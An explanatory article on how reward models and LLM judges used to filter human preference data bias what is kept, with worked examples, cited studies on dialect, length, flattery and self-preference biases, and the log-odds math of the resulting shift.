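# Selection bias from learned judges that filter human feedback data

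## How learned judges filter human feedback

Companies that build conversational AI systems train them partly on human feedback. People record which of a system's responses they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely. Raw feedback contains careless clicks, misread questions and prompts that no response could answer well, so developers often clean it before training. They cannot check millions of records by hand, so many use a learned judge, a model that scores responses or feedback records. A filter is a rule that uses those scores to determine which records to keep.

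Selection bias occurs when the records an analyst has differ systematically from the records the analyst wants to know about. A learned judge can cause it when its mistakes lean in one direction. If a judge undervalues short answers, a filter built on it will delete many records in which a person preferred a short answer. The remaining records will then understate how often people prefer short answers, even if every record is genuine.

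### Comparisons, rewards and reward models

Annotators usually give feedback by comparing two responses to a prompt and marking the better one. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six families of language models, describes crowdworkers at Anthropic choosing between two replies at each turn of a live chat, and annotators at OpenAI ranking four to nine responses at a time. A ranking can be split into pairs, so training uses comparisons in both cases.

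People disagree with one another about such pairs, so any model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score, its reward *r*, and makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference *r*_A − *r*_B is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means that half of people prefer A. A gap of 1 means that about 73% do, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of −1 about 27%. The reward gap equals the log-odds that a person prefers A. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The data therefore determine only the gaps, through the share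 of people who chose each response.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that returns one number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on the comparisons by minimising −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_other), a loss that falls as the preferred response's score *r* rises relative to the other's. The trained reward model then scores responses from the language model under development in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Both methods train on the comparisons as given, so a filter that changes them affects both.

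### Two kinds of learned judge

Some learned judges are reward models trained on other comparisons or, in some cases, on the same dataset they are used to clean. Such a judge scores both responses in a human comparison and picks the one with the higher score.

Other judges are general-purpose language models given written instructions. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt with instructions to act as an impartial evaluator, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the responses, and finish with a verdict for one response or a tie. A prompted judge needs no training on comparisons, but it can cost more to run. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) estimate that judging about 160,000 comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o costs roughly $350. A single reward model scored the same data in under an hour on four graphics processors.

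Language models prompted to act as judges match human choices only moderately well. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three such judges each agreed with people about 70% of the time. The researchers excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer, so much of the disagreement is probably about taste. A filter that required agreement with one of these judges would have deleted about 30% of the comparisons.

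### What the filters do

The records that pass a filter are the kept data, and the others are the rejected data. (The literature also uses "rejected" for the losing response within a pair.) Yeh and Li compare 13 cleaning methods, which include most of the common forms of filter.

The simplest method, the agreement filter, keeps a comparison only if the judge and the human prefer the same response. In Yeh and Li's version, GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 10, and the filter deletes the comparison if the response the human rejected scores higher.

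A second approach filters comparisons by their reward gap. Following earlier work, Yeh and Li train eight reward models on the dataset itself, average their scores, and subtract the reward of the response the person rejected from the reward of the one they preferred. The filter then drops the 10% to 40% of comparisons with the lowest values. Because the value is negative when the models score the rejected response higher, the filter removes the strongest disagreements between judge and human before it reaches the near-ties. A rule that dropped pairs with similar rewards, whichever response the person chose, would remove only the near-ties.

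Developers can also filter comparisons with several judges. Yeh and Li use six public reward models and test two rules, deleting a comparison either when all six disagree with the person or when more than half do. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on grammatical error correction, applies a stricter vote to model-generated labels, keeping a pair only if three language models are unanimous and discarding two-to-one splits. Four people then reviewed 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77% of the kept pairs and 58% of the discarded ones, though the second figure is rough because only 19 discarded pairs reached a consensus. By the reviewers' judgment, the discarded labels were less accurate on average but still often correct. Voting is also much less useful when judges share the same faults. *Agreement Overstates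 Evidence* (2026) finds that when a subgroup of judges fails together, a plain 75% supermajority is less precise than a rule that accounts for the clustering.

Some filters screen the prompts and ignore the human's choice. One method in Yeh and Li's benchmark has a model attach descriptive tags to each prompt, uses the number of tags as a measure of complexity, and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. Other developers use a language model to grade how clearly the user wrote the prompt.

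Finally, a developer may flip a suspect label instead of deleting the record, making the rejected response the preferred one. Flipping corrects a misclick, but it doesn't help when both responses are harmful or the prompt is only a greeting, and it introduces an error if the human was right. Yeh and Li found that deletion generally produced better models than flipping.

### Two documented pipelines

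*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes what is probably the largest publicly documented filtering pipeline. To train a family of reward models, the team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and discarded 14 million of them (35%).

Their procedure had two stages. In the first, human annotators and language models reviewed fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds, and the team trained a reward model on the results. In the second, that reward model scored the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair passed immediately if the model gave its recorded label a probability above one half, that is, if the model agreed with the label. Where they disagreed, a group of language models made the final decision after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. The team also trained another reward model on human-verified labels alone and used it for a further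 check, which a pair passed if its label matched this model and either the first reward model or the language models. For one experimental release, the team recovered some of the discarded pairs by flipping their labels, and it checked samples of the filter's decisions against human judgement.

Liu and colleagues say that not all of the discarded pairs are wrong or useless, and that some bias is unavoidable when models do the filtering. But their pipeline is weaker evidence about lost human opinion than its size suggests. They sent all the originally human-labelled pairs to the first stage, so most of the 14 million discarded labels must have come from models.

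Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from five public collections of preference pairs, some labelled by humans and some by GPT-4. They kept a pair only if a language model rated the prompt "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy", a reward model scored the recorded winner above the loser, and the winner's reward cleared a threshold. In four of the five collections, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs, so the agreement condition alone would remove 20–30% of each. The final dataset of 190,000 pairs is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the largest of the five collections. Because the pool also included the other four, the team must have removed more than 30% of it.

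The first version of UltraMix unintentionally contained a smaller share of information requests and reasoning tasks than TuluDPO. Information requests fell from 49% (38% by another count in the same paper) to 28.5%, and reasoning tasks fell from 19% to 6%. Models trained on this version were slightly worse at following instructions than those trained on TuluDPO. None of the selection conditions mentioned information requests. Part of the shift presumably came from pooling several collections, but Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the quality and reward conditions had also removed useful examples. They added back 3,000 information and reasoning pairs under looser limits. They could see the problem because every record was labeled with a task category and they had TuluDPO for comparison.

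### Filtering before and after people label

Chalkidis examines separately how developers select the prompts that annotators see and how they filter the preferences that annotators return, and finds that the companies document both poorly. Filtering before labelling removes prompts or response pairs before anyone has compared them, while filtering after labelling discards existing human labels.

A dataset can be filtered both before and after annotators record their preferences. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, removed 23% of its samples before annotation because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific. It removed another 15% afterwards because annotators could not agree on a preference. People made these decisions, but a learned judge can filter at either stage.

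A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it accepted. A developer who filters before labelling is in much the same position, but can still send the rejected pairs to annotators if the text was kept. A developer who filters after labelling has already paid for the labels and has them on file, and can exclude the rejected records from training without deleting them.

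When filtering happens after labelling, selection can depend on the outcome itself. An agreement filter deletes a record because of which response the person chose. The bank can refuse people it expects to default, but it has to decide before any default has happened.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, each between a brief response and a long one. People prefer the brief response in 5,000 of them and the long response in the other 5,000. Suppose also that every label is sincere and none deserves removal. The target population, meaning all the feedback that ought to inform training, is then the full 10,000. (In real data it would leave out records that do deserve removal, such as spam.)

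The developer applies an agreement filter whose judge leans toward length. The filter keeps 60% of the "brief" labels and 90% of the "long" ones:

| Human label | Collected | Keep probability | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 5,000 | 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Long | 5,000 | 0.9 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.75 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

The keep probability is the chance that a record with given features, and perhaps a given label, passes the filter. In an invented example, a judge disputes the labels on 2,500 of 10,000 pairs, and the developer deletes those pairs. Of the 7,500 that survive, 3,000 favour brevity, so apparent support for brevity is 40%, while true support is 50%. The overall agreement of 75% is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues measured. If the developer flipped the disputed labels instead of deleting them, the dataset would contain 3,500 "brief"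 labels and 6,500 "long" ones, which are the judge's own verdicts on all 10,000 pairs.

The bias comes from the filter keeping records from the two groups at different rates, 0.6 and 0.9. A filter that kept 75% of both groups would also delete 2,500 records, but it would leave 3,750 in each group, so each group's share would stay at 50%.

### Selection on observables and on unobservables

Statisticians and econometricians divide selection problems according to what the keep probability depends on. Write *X* for the features that the dataset records, such as the text of the prompt and both responses, *Y* for the human label, and *S* = 1 for a record that the filter keeps. Under selection on observables,

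P(*S* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*S* = 1 | *X*)

so that, among records with the same features, keeping has nothing to do with the label. The label is then "missing at random" given *X*. A filter that screens prompts by their wording fits this description as long as the developer saves the text. It may delete most questions about cooking, but the cooking comparisons that remain still show the right split of opinion about cooking.

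Under selection on unobservables the equation fails, because whether a record is kept also depends on the label or on unrecorded causes of it. The label is then "missing not at random". The agreement filter in the example is one such case. An unrecorded cause could be the firm that supplied the annotators. If a filter drops most records from a firm whose staff like short answers, and the dataset does not record which firm supplied each record, the remaining labels will favour longer answers and the dataset will contain no sign of the cause. The word "unobservable" is slightly misleading for filters that run after labelling, since the developer could observe the label at the time. It describes the position of someone who has only the kept data.

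Of the two reward-gap rules described earlier, the one that subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's depends on which response the person chose, while the one that uses only the size of the gap does not. This holds only if the judge's scores do not depend on the person's choice.

### Label noise and unrepresentative annotators

Selection bias is easy to confuse with label noise, which is error in the labels themselves. If one person in ten in the example pressed the wrong button, 500 "brief" labels would become "long" and 500 would change the other way, leaving 5,000 of each. Random errors at the same rate would make an uneven split more even, changing 8,000 against 2,000 to 7,400 against 2,600.

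Developers filter to reduce noise, and models trained on filtered data often scored better in Yeh and Li's benchmark. But a filter that reduces noise can also introduce selection bias. Yeh and Li treat a dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable records and define cleaning as removing or correcting the unreliable ones. They acknowledge that without ground truth they cannot measure how many good records a method removes by mistake, and they warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

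An unrepresentative pool of annotators is a separate problem that exists before any filter runs. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI's early instruction-following work used about 40 contractors, three quarters of them under 35, and that the crowdworkers in a comparable Anthropic project all lived in the United States. If such a group likes long answers more than the public does, its labels will overstate the public's preference for length even if the developer keeps every label. Recruiting a broader group could correct the 5,000–5,000 split in the example if that split were wrong, but the filter would still keep 60% of one side and 90% of the other.

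## What learned judges wrongly reject

A learned judge can wrongly reject many records without biasing a dataset, if it does so at the same rate for every kind of record. The main harm is then that rare kinds of record may become too few to learn from.

The judge's mistakes change the composition of the kept data when they depend on something about the record. In that example, the judge favored one kind of response, which shifted the split of opinion. A judge can also be less accurate on one kind of record, which then makes up a smaller share of the kept data, even if the split of opinion within it stays the same.

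### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and sound patterns. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on it. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test set, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a worse one. They used rule-based software to translate all of the text from mainstream American English into African American Language, then measured how often each model still scored the preferred response higher. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

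An accuracy gap of this size would have little effect by itself. If 10% of comparisons were in African American Language, and a filter kept 76% of them and 80% of the others, their share of the dataset would fall only to about 9.5%. A preference for mainstream wording could do more harm, because it affects which of two responses the judge picks. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream reply higher on average than the same reply in that dialect. An agreement filter built on one of these models would tend to delete the labels of people who preferred the dialect reply. It is unclear how many people that would be. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

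The translations are the weak point of the study. Reviewers had rated the output of part of the translation software as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5, so some of the accuracy drop may be a reaction to stilted text. The researchers also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, many of them tweets. Nine models favoured the African American Language version, six favoured the mainstream version and two showed no significant difference. But this test was also limited, because the texts had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot replies.

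More recent work also finds that the bias depends on context. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, reports that reward models gave higher values to isolated word fragments found only in African American Language than to those found only in mainstream English. In full reasoning problems, the dialect drew penalties that varied with the task and the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested on tweets by native speakers favoured a mainstream continuation, even after text in the dialect. A model that favours mainstream English when continuing text may not do so when judging it, but these results give no reason to think that newer models have lost the bias.

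### Length, flattery and vagueness

Judges also respond to an answer's style, often more strongly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority verdict was compared with the choices of four reward models and three prompted language models. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

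The conflict varied widely by feature. For reward models, it exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness, where the models picked the worse style far more often than people did, but was only about 15% on list formatting, which people also liked.

Flattery shows why the rate of conflict is not enough to predict bias. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but frequently on different pairs, so they conflicted with the majority about 40% of the time. An agreement filter built on them would delete many labels, with roughly equal numbers for and against flattery. The prompted models chose the flattering response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A filter built on those models would mostly delete labels from people who had rejected flattery.

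The 39.4% figure comes from pairs designed to isolate a single feature, so it probably overstates how often the same judges would conflict with people on ordinary feedback. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 ordinary choices by researchers between AI-written answers to scientific questions. They estimated the separate influence of several features on people and on four judges. Length had no significant effect on people's choices, but two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers. Adding an instruction meant to counter length bias changed at most 3% of any judge's verdicts.

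Skywork-Critic, a judge trained specifically to evaluate responses, had almost no preference for length but a strong preference for answers with fewer citations. When the gap in citation counts grew by one standard deviation, the chance that it chose the answer with more citations fell by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for people. A judge can therefore have little length bias, the best-known kind, and still delete labels selectively.

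Attempts to correct judges have also had uneven results. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and vagueness improved most, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correcting a reward model for length can shift training pressure onto other features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

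### Where newer judges have improved

The clearest improvement is that newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve prompted judges with human labels on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. When the order of the two responses was swapped, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 83–87% of their verdicts, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, kept 31%. If the developer randomises the order, a judge that leans toward the first response makes mistakes unrelated to content, so the filter mainly loses data rather than biasing what remains.

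Length bias has lasted longer. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. In comparisons of overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses may also have had better content, so the gap doesn't purely measure a preference for length.

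The best judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five strongest all gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. A filter that deletes a label only when every judge disagrees with it would still delete these labels. In more than half of these cases, the person called a tie and the judges all picked the same winner. Some of the conflicts may be human error, since one annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the work. The newest judges tested date from 2025, so the results do not cover models released in 2026.

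### Judges that favour related models

Preference datasets often pair responses from different language models, and the judge may come from the same family as one of them. Testing for favouritism is difficult because a judge may often pick its own family's responses because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared responses from all four. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality.

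None of this work ran an agreement filter on human feedback, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the effect. If people compared responses from families A and B 10,000 times and preferred each family half the time, a neutral judge that agreed with them 70% of the time would keep 3,500 labels favouring each family. If the judge came from family A and was 6.7 percentage points more likely to pick A's response whatever the person chose (the average effect that Awuni and colleagues found), it would keep 76.7% of the labels favouring A and 63.3% of those favouring B. The filter would still keep 7,000 labels in total, but apparent support for A would rise from 50% to about 55%.

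Judges differ in how much they favour related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairs of judges and related models and found favouritism of 5 to 11 points in nine of them. The largest was GPT-5's preference for responses from an early version of GPT-4. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied eight judges ranking answers to medical questions and found that judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

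*Re-Search* (2026) reports a smaller effect in three newer open-weight judges, which rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. One of them, Gemma, also rated every model about 1.2 points higher. This general leniency does not affect an agreement filter, because it raises both scores in a pair, but it would let more records through a filter with a fixed minimum score, such as the one used to build UltraMix.

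Familiarity is one likely cause of favouritism. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to the judge, and found that text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token (a word or piece of a word). Accounting for this reduced the judge's estimated preference for its own family by 61%. This suggests that judges may favour any text that resembles their own, including text from a model with a different name, but it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

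In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by training small models on the outputs of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 and then using the same three models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini were paired, each judge gave the model trained on its own outputs a win rate 24–28% above the average of the two judges' rates. When GPT-4o and Llama were paired, the effect was close to zero. A developer who checks only the names of the models in a dataset could therefore miss a relationship that biases the judge, or worry about one that has little effect.

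Judges can also learn favouritism from their training labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one judge on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations and another on GPT-3.5's. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was right 18% of the time, and the judge trained on GPT-3.5's was right 27% of the time. When the researchers kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the first judge stayed at 18% and the second fell to 23%. Filtering the labels by agreement therefore did not remove the bias, probably because the written explanations still carried it.

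### Audits of filters on pretraining data

Audits of wrongly rejected data are more common for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from very large collections of text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and mainstream English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language documents.

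This result is weaker because the researchers used a classifier to identify African American Language, selecting documents to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. When native speakers checked texts from another web collection that met the same threshold, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter might reasonably remove.

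In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 web sentences and say whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that four pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate across all flagged text.

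The mistakes also appear to affect some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Word lists ignore context, so they can easily flag discussion of a group as abuse or pornography.

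These rates should not be applied to feedback data, because a pretraining filter scores a single document with no human choice attached, and many of the filters in these audits are much cruder than a modern reward model. The closest equivalent in feedback is a filter that screens prompts. If it rejects prompts written in a dialect, it also removes the preferences of the people who wrote them. Neither audit tested anything like an agreement filter, but they do show that automated filters in practical use can reject a lot of material that human reviewers would keep.

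### When disagreement looks like error

The human majority has so far been the standard for judging mistakes, but it is a poor standard on contested questions, because a person who disagrees with it may not be mistaken. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions, from sincere differences in how people weigh qualities like accuracy, brevity and empathy. They cite an analysis of the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

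An agreement filter treats both kinds of disagreement the same way. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 sincere labels on questions that divide people 70 to 30. A judge that always sides with the majority would score perfectly on a test that uses majority verdicts as the right answers. A filter built on it would keep all 700 majority labels and delete all 300 minority ones, leaving a dataset that shows unanimous agreement. A judge that sided with the majority 80% of the time would keep 560 majority labels and 60 minority ones, raising the majority's share from 70% to 90%. A judge that chose at random would keep 350 and 150, preserving the original split. On these questions, making the judge more accurate by this measure therefore makes the distortion worse.

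Judges' other biases may also be strongest on matters of taste. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured related models by an average of 5.7 points on overall quality, compared with 1.7 points on safety. Li and colleagues found that the bias they studied mainly affected subjective questions.

Many public preference datasets store only a consensus label for each pair, so minority views are lost before any filter runs. A developer who only wants to know which response is more popular may not mind this loss, since the winner stays the same. It matters more if the model is meant to reflect how divided people are, or to serve people whose preferences differ from the majority's.

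Sincere disagreement is hard to tell from error. If a dataset has only one label per comparison, a minority choice looks the same as a misclick. Repeated labels help, because careless mistakes should scatter across the data, while real differences of opinion tend to recur on the same questions or among the same annotators. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers release every annotator's label, as HelpSteer2 did after first publishing only averages.

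## How filtering changes the preferences a model learns

When a filter keeps the two possible labels at different rates, the distortion depends only on the ratio of the two keep probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives its exact size.

### The shift in log-odds

Take all the comparisons with the same recorded features *x*. Write *Y* = 1 if the person preferred response A and *Y* = 0 if the person preferred response B, and let *S* = 1 mean, as before, that the filter keeps the record. Let *k*₁ be the chance that the filter keeps a label for A, and *k*₀ the chance that it keeps a label for B. By Bayes' rule,

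P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *S* = 1) = *k*₁ × P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) / P(*S* = 1 | *x*)

P(*Y* = 0 | *x*, *S* = 1) = *k*₀ × P(*Y* = 0 | *x*) / P(*S* = 1 | *x*)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the common denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds among kept labels = true log-odds + ln(*k*₁ / *k*₀)

In the earlier example, the filter kept 60% of the labels favoring brief responses and 90% of those favoring long ones. This shifts the log-odds of preferring a brief response by ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405. Opinion was evenly split, so the true log-odds were 0. After filtering they are −0.405, which corresponds to 40% of the remaining labels favoring brief responses.

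The overall severity of the filter doesn't affect the shift. A filter that kept 6% of one label and 9% of the other would delete over 90% of the data and produce the same shift. The shift is constant in log-odds but not in percentage points. A filter that turns 50% into 40% would turn 70% into 61% and 90% into 86%, so the apparent share changes most when people are closely divided.

In the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is the log-odds, so a reward model with enough data and capacity will learn the true gap plus ln(*k*₁/*k*₀). DPO has the same problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry probabilities, with a reward defined by how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

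This formula is well established outside preference learning. Fithian and Hastie (2014) derive it for logistic regression in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, as part of a method for shrinking very large datasets. They note that it still holds when the keep probabilities vary with the features.

### Why a result from epidemiology is less reassuring here

Epidemiologists have long worked with data selected by outcome. In a case-control study of a rare disease, researchers recruit many of the people who have it and only a small fraction of those who don't. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, presents a classic result from Prentice and Pyke (1979). If a logistic regression describes the population correctly, this kind of sampling shifts its intercept by the log of the ratio of the two sampling rates and leaves every slope unchanged. This property, which only the logistic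 model has, lets researchers estimate how strongly a factor such as smoking is associated with the disease.

Despite this result, filtering can change the scores a reward model learns, because the model has no intercept to absorb the shift. Its prediction is the difference between two responses' scores, which must change sign when the responses swap places, so it can't include a constant term. If a filter favours long answers, the extra log-odds have to go into the scores of those answers.

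If people's true reward gap rises by 0.5 and the filter's ln(*k*₁/*k*₀) rises by 0.3 for each extra hundred words, a reward model trained on the kept data will learn a slope of 0.8 per hundred words. This is a simple extension of the case-control result, because a biased judge's keep probabilities depend on the two responses as well as the outcome, while those in a case-control study depend only on the outcome.

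### Adding the judge's reward to the human's

The formula becomes especially simple for an agreement filter. Suppose that for a given pair the judge votes for A with probability *q*, and that its vote is independent of the person's choice once the pair is fixed. A label for A survives if the judge votes for A, so *k*₁ = *q*. A label for B survives if the judge votes for B, so *k*₀ = 1 − *q*. The shift is then ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is the judge's own log-odds of preferring A. If the judge's votes also follow a Bradley–Terry model, this is the judge's reward gap, and

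learned reward gap = human reward gap + judge reward gap

Nobody appears to have published this sum for preference data, though it follows from Fithian and Hastie's formula in one step.

If 70% of people and 90% of the judge's votes favour A, the filter keeps 630 of the 700 labels for A and 30 of the 300 for B. Of the 660 kept labels, 95.5% favour A. In log-odds, 0.85 from the people and 2.20 from the judge add up to 3.04 (the difference is due to rounding). When people and the judge favour different answers, whichever preference is stronger in log-odds determines which answer most of the kept labels favour. If 60% of people prefer A but only 30% of the judge's votes do, about 39% of the kept labels favour A, and the model learns that people prefer B.

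Fithian and Hastie's own method does the opposite of an agreement filter. They fit a rough preliminary model, then preferentially keep the records whose labels were unlikely under that model. These labels carry most of the information, and an agreement filter deletes them. The log-odds in their subset equal the true log-odds minus the preliminary model's, so they add the preliminary model's back at the end. If the logistic model is correct and the preliminary model is accurate and fitted to separate data, their estimates have only twice the variance of estimates from the full dataset, even if the subset is tiny.

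With several judges, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. The table applies the formula to one judge and to the two six-judge rules that Yeh and Li tested, again with 70% of people favouring A. It assumes that each judge votes for A 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Keep probability, label for A | Keep probability, label for B | Share of kept labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
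| No filter | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Delete if the single judge disagrees | 0.900 | 0.100 | 95.5% |
| Delete if more than half of six judges disagree | 0.999 | 0.016 | 99.3% |
| Delete only if all six judges disagree | 1.000 | 0.469 | 83.3% |

Real judges share many of their mistakes, so both six-judge rules would give results closer to the single-judge result. If all six judges always voted alike, all three filters would give 95.5%.

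### When the judge's vote is not independent

Most real filters apply a fixed rule rather than a random vote. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so *q* is either 0 or 1 for each pair, and every label that survives matches the judge's preference. The human labelers then affect only how likely the pair is to survive.

The calculation can still describe a group of similar pairs that the model in training treats alike, with *q* as the share of the group in which the judge picks A. But independence is less likely to hold within a group, because the person and the judge both react to details that differ from pair to pair. Suppose again that the person prefers A in 70% of pairs and the judge picks A in 90%, but that the judge is somewhat better than chance at spotting the pairs in which the person preferred B. If the person and the judge agree on A in 66% of pairs and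 on B in 6%, then 66/72 of the kept labels favour A, or about 92%, compared with 95.5% under independence.

The judge in the example of brief and long answers also tracks people's choices. Its two keep probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, whereas an independent judge's would add up to 1. The general formula, ln(*k*₁/*k*₀), holds in every case, but the shortcut of adding the judge's reward requires independence.

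A judge trained on the labels it is filtering can violate independence more severely. If it has memorised the labels, it will agree with nearly all of them, so both keep probabilities will approach 1 and an agreement filter built on it will have little effect, good or bad.

Filters that use a reward-gap cutoff distort some comparisons more than others. With a lenient cutoff, near-ties keep all their labels, so filtering doesn't shift the preferences they show, but annotators appear unanimous wherever the judge is confident.

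### Overconfidence

An agreement filter can distort the preferences a model learns even if the judge always leans toward the same response as most people. In the example above, the model correctly learns which response people prefer, but it learns a reward gap of 3.04 when the true gap is 0.85. If the judge's reward gaps matched people's exactly, every learned gap would be double the true one.

The size of the gap matters because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from a starting model, with a constant β setting the penalty's strength. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose the starting model produces A and the other response equally often, and β is 1. When the trained model gives one of the two, it produces A 70%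 of the time with the true gap and 95.5% of the time with the inflated gap. The developer would get the same result from the true reward by cutting β to about 0.28.

If the filter inflated every gap by the same factor, which would require the judge's gaps to be proportional to people's, the developer could undo the effect by raising β. Developers often choose β by trying several values, so they might do this without knowing the cause. A judge that gives more weight to length and less to accuracy than people do will inflate some gaps more than others, and no single value of β can correct that.

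With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the response with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as preference collapse, because minority preferences have no influence on what the model produces. They also warn that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. Its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on unanimous labels has no natural stopping point. A related method, identity preference optimisation, uses a squared loss with a fixed target margin. This limits the overconfidence, but it can't recover the minority labels that the filter deleted.

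Sharper labels are an improvement if the 30% who chose B misread the question. If they did prefer B, the labels should reflect that disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues this and proposes training models on the full distribution of annotators' labels.

Some evidence suggests that filters remove wrong labels. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an AI agent to behave better in one than in the other, and used the instruction as the label. They then kept a pair only if two language models both preferred the intended winner. Three people judged each of 150 pairs from before filtering. The human majority agreed with the label in 110 of the 150 pairs (73.3%) and in 88 of the 104 that passed the filter (84.6%).

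These counts fit the log-odds formula. The filter kept 80% of the pairs whose label the majority endorsed and 40% of the others, which doubled the odds of agreement from 2.75 to 5.5 and raised the agreement rate from 73.3% to 84.6%. The higher rate is an improvement for someone who wants correct labels, but it overstates how often the instruction made a difference that people could see, for which 73.3% is the better estimate. Because the labels came from instructions rather than people's choices, the study illustrates the arithmetic but does not measure how much human opinion filtering removes.

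In a second check, of the Skywork pipeline, Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with 86% of the labels that passed a filter using two of the team's new reward models, compared with 72% and 69% for filters using two earlier models. The team concluded that its filtering reduces systematic bias.

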